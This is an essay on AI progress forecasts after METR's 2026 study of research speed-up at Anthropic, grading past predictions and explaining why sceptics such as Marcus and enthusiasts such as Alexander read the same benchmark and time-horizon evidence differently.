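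On 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They infer from the study that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it used to. METR's estimates imply nearly the same figure, since 80% of a 90% increase is a 72% increase, or 1.72 times the earlier pace. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November 2026.

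Their forecasts now centre on a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. Kokotajlo had previously estimated a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and their estimates of the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

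Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent rise in models' research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs gives late 2027, and extending workers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. They also filtered the simulated futures from their existing model, keeping only those that matched METR's estimate. The median date in these was February 2027, but it was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

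The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it seems, because most of them use data from one company over about a year. Filtering the simulations also makes the result depend heavily on METR's estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7 times, and a report like METR's is ten times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. The odds then rise from 4:96 to 40:96, which is a 29% chance. The report would have to be 24 times as likely to raise the chance to 50%. This calculation is a reason for caution only if the original 4% was trustworthy, and Lifland and colleagues now think their model was wrong, although they couldn't establish why.

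If the same 80% applied to METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times, which includes all developers' models, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3 times, which would have surprised people much less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that much of METR's evidence remains redacted, and that even Ajeya Cotra, who finds the acceleration alarming, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

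Other forecasters changed their estimates less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks much of the revision was overdue. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Moving a date back by years and then forward again within twelve months shows how little the available data constrain it. Frequent revision is not a fault in itself, though. A forecaster who could predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it, so honest revisions should go in both directions, as these did.

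### The record side by side

In the table, "too slow" means that progress was faster than the forecast, and "too fast" means the opposite.

| Made | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | Test scores and time horizons kept rising | Too slow on tests, but no deadline |
| June 2022 | Alexander: three of five image prompts by June 2025 | Five of five | Correct, though "a few months" was too fast |
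| 2022 | Tournament panels: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | Scores much higher | Too slow |
| Around the start of 2025 | Survey: 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| Around the start of 2025 | Survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% | Too fast, on a flawed test |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within six months | About 80% at Anthropic in May 2026, 25–40% elsewhere early that year | Too fast |
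| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: numerical predictions for 2025 | 65% of the pace, later revised to 75% | Too fast, except on revenue |
| 2025 | LEAP panel: 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 | Too slow |
| Early 2025 | Metaculus: general AI around 2031 | Not yet due | Forecasters moved it later |
| August 2026 | AI Futures: under 4% for a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | About 1.7, inferred from METR's study | Too slow, if the estimate holds |

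### Which forecasts get counted

Choosing different forecasts would give a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions, and in September only one of the five that had come due was right. Todd concluded a month later that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Both findings can be accurate, because bold claims by famous people attract attention, while hardly anyone remembers that a panel's median was too low. The ledger's sample is also so small that one success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

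Vague forecasts cannot be graded. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its own predictions each year and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them came true. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026) reports that, by that rule, last year's ten predictions produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 70% if partial hits count as successes and 20% if they count as failures. The newest set includes the prediction "AGI 2027" with no definition. LEAP, whose median date is 2050, specifies that AGI must beat professionals in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a person. The 23-year difference between the two dates is therefore partly due to how each forecast treats the definition of AGI.

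Anthropic's official forecast is somewhat easier to grade and is due now. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Mathematical proofs alone wouldn't fulfill the forecast, because it also covers biology and engineering.

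Forecasting panels have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, while executives have overestimated how fast it would change work. The one forecast in the ledger that came true was of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed include Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would replace radiologists and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Executives may have been more optimistic than panellists partly because they have products to sell.

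The pattern is weaker when the same people forecast both kinds of outcome. The LEAP panel's forecasts were too low on benchmarks, but also slightly too low on use at work. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. People have underestimated how much customers would buy and use AI, but they have also expected AI to do whole jobs on its own too soon.

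The difference comes partly from how each outcome is measured. A benchmark record needs only one developer to succeed once, with whatever model, software and budget work best. The share of code that AI writes across an industry is an average that includes firms with old systems, cautious managers or no AI tools. *AI 2027* shows the effect within one forecast. Its central path for the 80% time horizon was almost exactly right on METR's tasks in early 2026, but Naam calculates that the original scenario's figure for the length of real research tasks agents can handle is more than 100 times too high. The forecast's authors had expected some gap of this kind, and Naam's comparison mixes different ways of timing tasks.

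## Why sceptics and enthusiasts read the same record differently

Sceptics and enthusiasts can each find support in the record of past forecasts. Which results seem more important to them depends on how they answer five questions: which success rate counts, whether fixing a failure means the problem is solved, whether a trend needs a known cause, who has to prove their case, and whether future methods count as part of the trend. People combine these answers in different ways, so those called sceptics do not all hold the same view.

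### Half the time or nearly always

When METR published a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, some forecasters worried that the model had become too capable for the test to measure. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time, while the main weakness of generative AI is unreliability. He argued that the same tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% or 95% success. He granted that METR's curve for 80% success has the same general shape at a lower level.

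One of the main researchers behind METR's original study argues that the important result is the slope, not any single model's horizon. He says nobody can yet measure the 99% horizon Marcus wants, because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR's data therefore can't show how fast the 99% horizon is growing.

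In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues at Princeton measured reliability as well as accuracy, testing 15 models from two years of releases on two benchmarks. Their overall reliability score covers consistency across repeated runs, robustness to reworded requests and failing tools, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved only slightly, by five or ten percentage points in Narayanan's summary.

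Accuracy can hide this because an agent that scores 70% might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might have a 30% chance of failing any task. Only the first is easy to deploy, on the tasks it can do. For a task on which a share p of runs succeed, Rabanser and colleagues compute:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The first agent scores 1 for consistency on every task, and the second scores 0.16. An agent that always fails a task also scores 1, so if a new model raises success on that task from zero to 50%, its consistency there falls from 1 to 0 even though it has become more useful. Slow growth in this part of the score may therefore come partly from models starting to succeed at tasks they used to fail. This doesn't explain the weak results on the other parts.

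A reader of Marcus's essay suggested that both sides are right about different uses. A programmer who reviews an agent's work can keep the successes and discard the rest, so a 50% success rate is valuable, but a company that sends the output straight to customers needs a rate between 95% and 99.9%.

### Solved problem or patched instance

Alexander treats current failures as temporary because newer models have so often passed the tests that older ones failed. Marcus looks at whether the same general kinds of failure recur, even if a newer model handles a particular prompt correctly. He borrows an argument from cognitive psychology that different mechanisms can produce the same output, so a correct picture tells us little about how a model made it. He also found that GPT-4o misread its own faulty pictures when he asked it to check them.

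The two accounts imply different results on new prompts. If developers had only patched the published failures, newer models would have done no better than older ones on unpublished prompts. Kamath and colleagues released the GenEval 2 prompts after all the models in their comparison had come out, so developers could not have patched those exact prompts. People still judged far more pictures correct from the newer models than from the older ones.

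Developers could still patch more broadly by generating huge numbers of training pictures of counted, coloured and stacked objects. This would help with GenEval 2 but not with a request that depends on how a bicycle chain works. Davis's reruns fit this pattern fairly well. An enthusiast can answer that a patch covering nearly everything users ask for is as good as a solution. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but Marcus is asking whether the model has the general ability. He accepts that GPT-4o is markedly better than DALL-E 2 but denies that it has mastered compositionality.

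### Does a trend need a known cause?

Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that relying on trends is now more cautious than relying on theories. He contrasts trends with Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which forecast transformative AI by comparing projected training compute with the computation in human brains. Its median date was around 2052, but the date shifted by decades depending on whether training was assumed to resemble one person's learning or the whole of evolution. Measuring what models can do, as METR does, relies on fewer disputed assumptions.

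Yarrow Bouchard, who commented on the post, calls extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism". Her example is a car that would eventually pass the speed of light if it kept accelerating. At 100 km/h every ten seconds, that would take nearly three and a half years. People know the car will stop accelerating long before then because they know about engines and air resistance, which a chart of the first ten seconds wouldn't show. Marcus makes the same point with a 7.5-pound baby whose weight doubles in four months. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would weigh a trillion pounds at the age of 12.

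Both examples work because people know the top speed of cars and the weight of adults. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for AI, so the examples show that a limit exists but not whether it is near. Many people who extrapolate can also partly explain the trend by the growth of compute and better methods.

A causal model can be just as uncertain as a trend line. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project models how AI speeds up research, and its model allows time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. One reason to expect this is that an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. METR's author considers this a good argument. But he points out that changing one poorly known parameter, how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, can move the project's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

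In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Davis object to measuring tasks by how long they take humans. They think someone could assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would pass half of each. They conclude that the graph can't support predictions. If every horizon were off by that factor of 40, the doubling time would not change, but the date at which models reach any given task length would shift by about 21 months, assuming four months per doubling.

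Some evidence suggests that the doubling is not limited to METR's tasks. Another commenter on Schubert's post, Matrice Jacobine, cites studies by other organisations that found doubling times of about four months. Bouchard replied that at least one had copied METR's method and so could share its flaws. Jacobine answered that the tasks and the people timed were different. That rules out one set of badly chosen tasks as the explanation, but human time could still be a poor scale.

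### Who has to prove their case

Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI will stop short of a particular level. Schubert reaches a similar conclusion from companies' revenue. He thinks sceptics can plausibly attribute high share prices to hype, but that hype is a less plausible explanation for spending by people who use AI every day. Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, so he thinks anyone who expects such a slowdown should explain why. He accepts that the trend could break, but says expecting a break is no longer the conservative position.

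Bouchard answers that a narrow but useful technology could also earn a lot of money. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats revenue as evidence of general intelligence, but a weaker one to Schubert's claim that AI will become a large part of the economy.

Enthusiasts also point to the record of past forecasts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) attributes repeated underestimates to "exponential blindness". Its example is the S-curve paper by Ge and colleagues, which it considers debunked by models that OpenAI and Anthropic released the same day. However, these models mainly tested the paper's simpler curve. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls that in 2015 he distrusted speculative arguments about powerful AI, and admits that they worked "shockingly well". He still considers such reasoning risky, and cites the poor record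 of the Extropians, an earlier movement of technological optimists.

Nathan Witkin says METR's graph should not change anyone's expectations. He notes that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the number is out of date, but his doubt about messy work still applies. A commenter at the newsletter Transformer asked critics to write down exactly how far they expect the trend to generalise. He recalled that Marcus and others had doubted it would extend beyond software, and he thought METR's later work on other fields had probably proved them wrong, at least on some definitions.

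When the evidence is weak, forecasters can give a probability, whereas a court must still reach a verdict and so needs a burden of proof. A sceptic who predicts a plateau by 2028 is making as definite a claim as an enthusiast who predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks by then. In at least one numerical forecast, Marcus expected Mythos Preview to complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online freelance work.

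### Are new methods part of the trend?

Alexander treats successive methods as parts of one trend, just as propellers and jets were both part of the trend in airspeed. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around shortages of training data, and he sees no reason to assume that they have now stopped finding them, though he admits that nobody knows how long they can continue.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong foundation for truly advanced AI, which he believes will need "world models" trained on physical data as well as language (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). If he is right, past gains from language models are little help in predicting when their replacement will arrive.

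LeCun could be right about language models and the trend could still continue, if something better is ready in time. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told The Guardian that AI progress could stall if an unforeseen difficulty appeared and nobody solved it quickly, but he considers this unlikely. The record contains too few major discoveries to estimate how unlikely that is, as the Poisson calculation showed.

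Marcus accepts that coding agents have advanced, but gives much of the credit to code interpreters, automatic checks and other symbolic tools rather than larger models. He sees this as support for the hybrid systems he has long recommended. It undermines the claim that scaling alone will be enough, but not METR's trend, which tracks what whole systems can do, however developers improve them. He makes a stronger case against extrapolating when he argues that these techniques probably work best in coding and mathematics, where software can verify an answer. METR's November tests, in which models did well on scorable tasks and poorly at designing evaluations, are consistent with that.

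One can also trust the long trend without extending its latest jump, as Todd did with Mythos Preview.

### Two facts and where they lead

In June 2025 GPT-4o passed the bet's stained-glass prompt, the woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, which four earlier models had failed. Alexander takes the prompt as a sample of a general ability and concludes that the ability improved. Since earlier failures disappeared in the same way, he thinks today's failures probably will too. Marcus considers the same result but doesn't accept the prompt as a fair sample of that ability, because it had been public for three years. He finds new failures easily and expects to go on finding them.

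With time horizons, sceptics and enthusiasts disagree later in their reasoning. The 50% time horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The table shows how each side would reason from this.

| Step | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The horizon more than doubled | The horizon more than doubled |
| What improved | Ability on software tasks, as the trend predicted | Ability to pass half of a set of well-defined software tasks |
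| Other work | It will follow, perhaps after a delay | It may not follow where nobody can check answers automatically |
| Conclusion | AI will soon do most cognitive work | Scores will rise, but few whole jobs will disappear soon |

The two descriptions of what improved are compatible, and the disagreement is about other kinds of work. In *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, Bentham's Bulldog starts from METR's doubling times, estimates that AI's cognitive labour is growing hundreds of times faster than human labour, and concludes that an intelligence explosion is imminent. The argument works only if AI labour is a good substitute for human labour across most tasks, which a growth rate can't establish.

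Sceptics and enthusiasts also draw opposite lessons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, treats its steady rise across more than 40 benchmarks as alarming in itself, and as a reason to expect much faster progress than most people do, possibly including systems that build themselves. In the same month, Marcus used the index to argue against panic. He was answering people who thought Mythos Preview had broken the trend, and he argued that it was not far above it.

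### Rising scores and slow effects

Some people who seem to disagree about AI are making claims about different things. Narayanan told Mounk in an interview that "we're not AI skeptics". Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan as expecting AI to do any task that people can specify precisely enough, but Narayanan also expects the economic effects to take decades.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) argues that better models are only the first of four stages. Companies must then build products, users must learn to work with them, and organisations must change. Factory owners, for example, gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric one. They needed about 40 years to rearrange factories to make use of electricity's ability to deliver power anywhere. The piece estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of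 software work to begin with, which limits how much faster coding can help.

The economics blog Noahpinion goes further, arguing that AGI, or something beyond it, has already arrived, but it also says that "the world remains much the same".

Schubert discusses a survey in which economists were asked to imagine that AI outperforms top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. They still projected annual growth of just 3.5% by 2050. Schubert suspects they hadn't fully absorbed the scenario. A commenter, Kevin Kuruc, replied that growth without AI might be only about 1.75%, in which case the forecast implies that AI would double it.

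Naam also disputes how far benchmark horizons apply to real research and whether the gains can produce further gains, rather than denying progress in general. Each of these views could be right even if test scores keep rising.

Researchers still disagree about AI that does AI research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers within a few years unless someone deliberately slows progress. Narayanan says his framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects unlike past ones. But he expects near-term self-improvement to help mainly with what software can measure, such as speed and efficiency, because nobody knows how to test creativity well. He adds that even a far more capable AI would have to wait for slow processes outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, often need 10 to 15 years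 of clinical trials.

### What interests can explain

Each side sometimes attributes the other's views to motives. Marcus and Davis wrote that METR's graph spread because people repeat what they want to believe. In an online discussion of the Astral Codex Ten essay on S-curves, one reader warned that Alexander had staked his reputation on AGI arriving within a year or two, so he had a personal interest in the trend continuing. Another replied that Alexander wants AI to slow down and would probably be relieved to see a plateau.

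It is easy to think of a motive for either conclusion. A reader of Astral Codex Ten first suspected that forecasters chose early dates for AGI because they hoped to live to see it, then decided that the bias ran the other way. He found that adjusting for people's supposed motives, instead of looking at their arguments and track record, was easy to justify but misleading.

The interests of whoever makes a claim matter more when outsiders can't check it. Anthropic sells AI models and redacted much of the evidence behind METR's study of its research, so readers have good reason to want independent confirmation. Clark has a stake in Anthropic, but anyone can check his reading of the index against Epoch's published scores.
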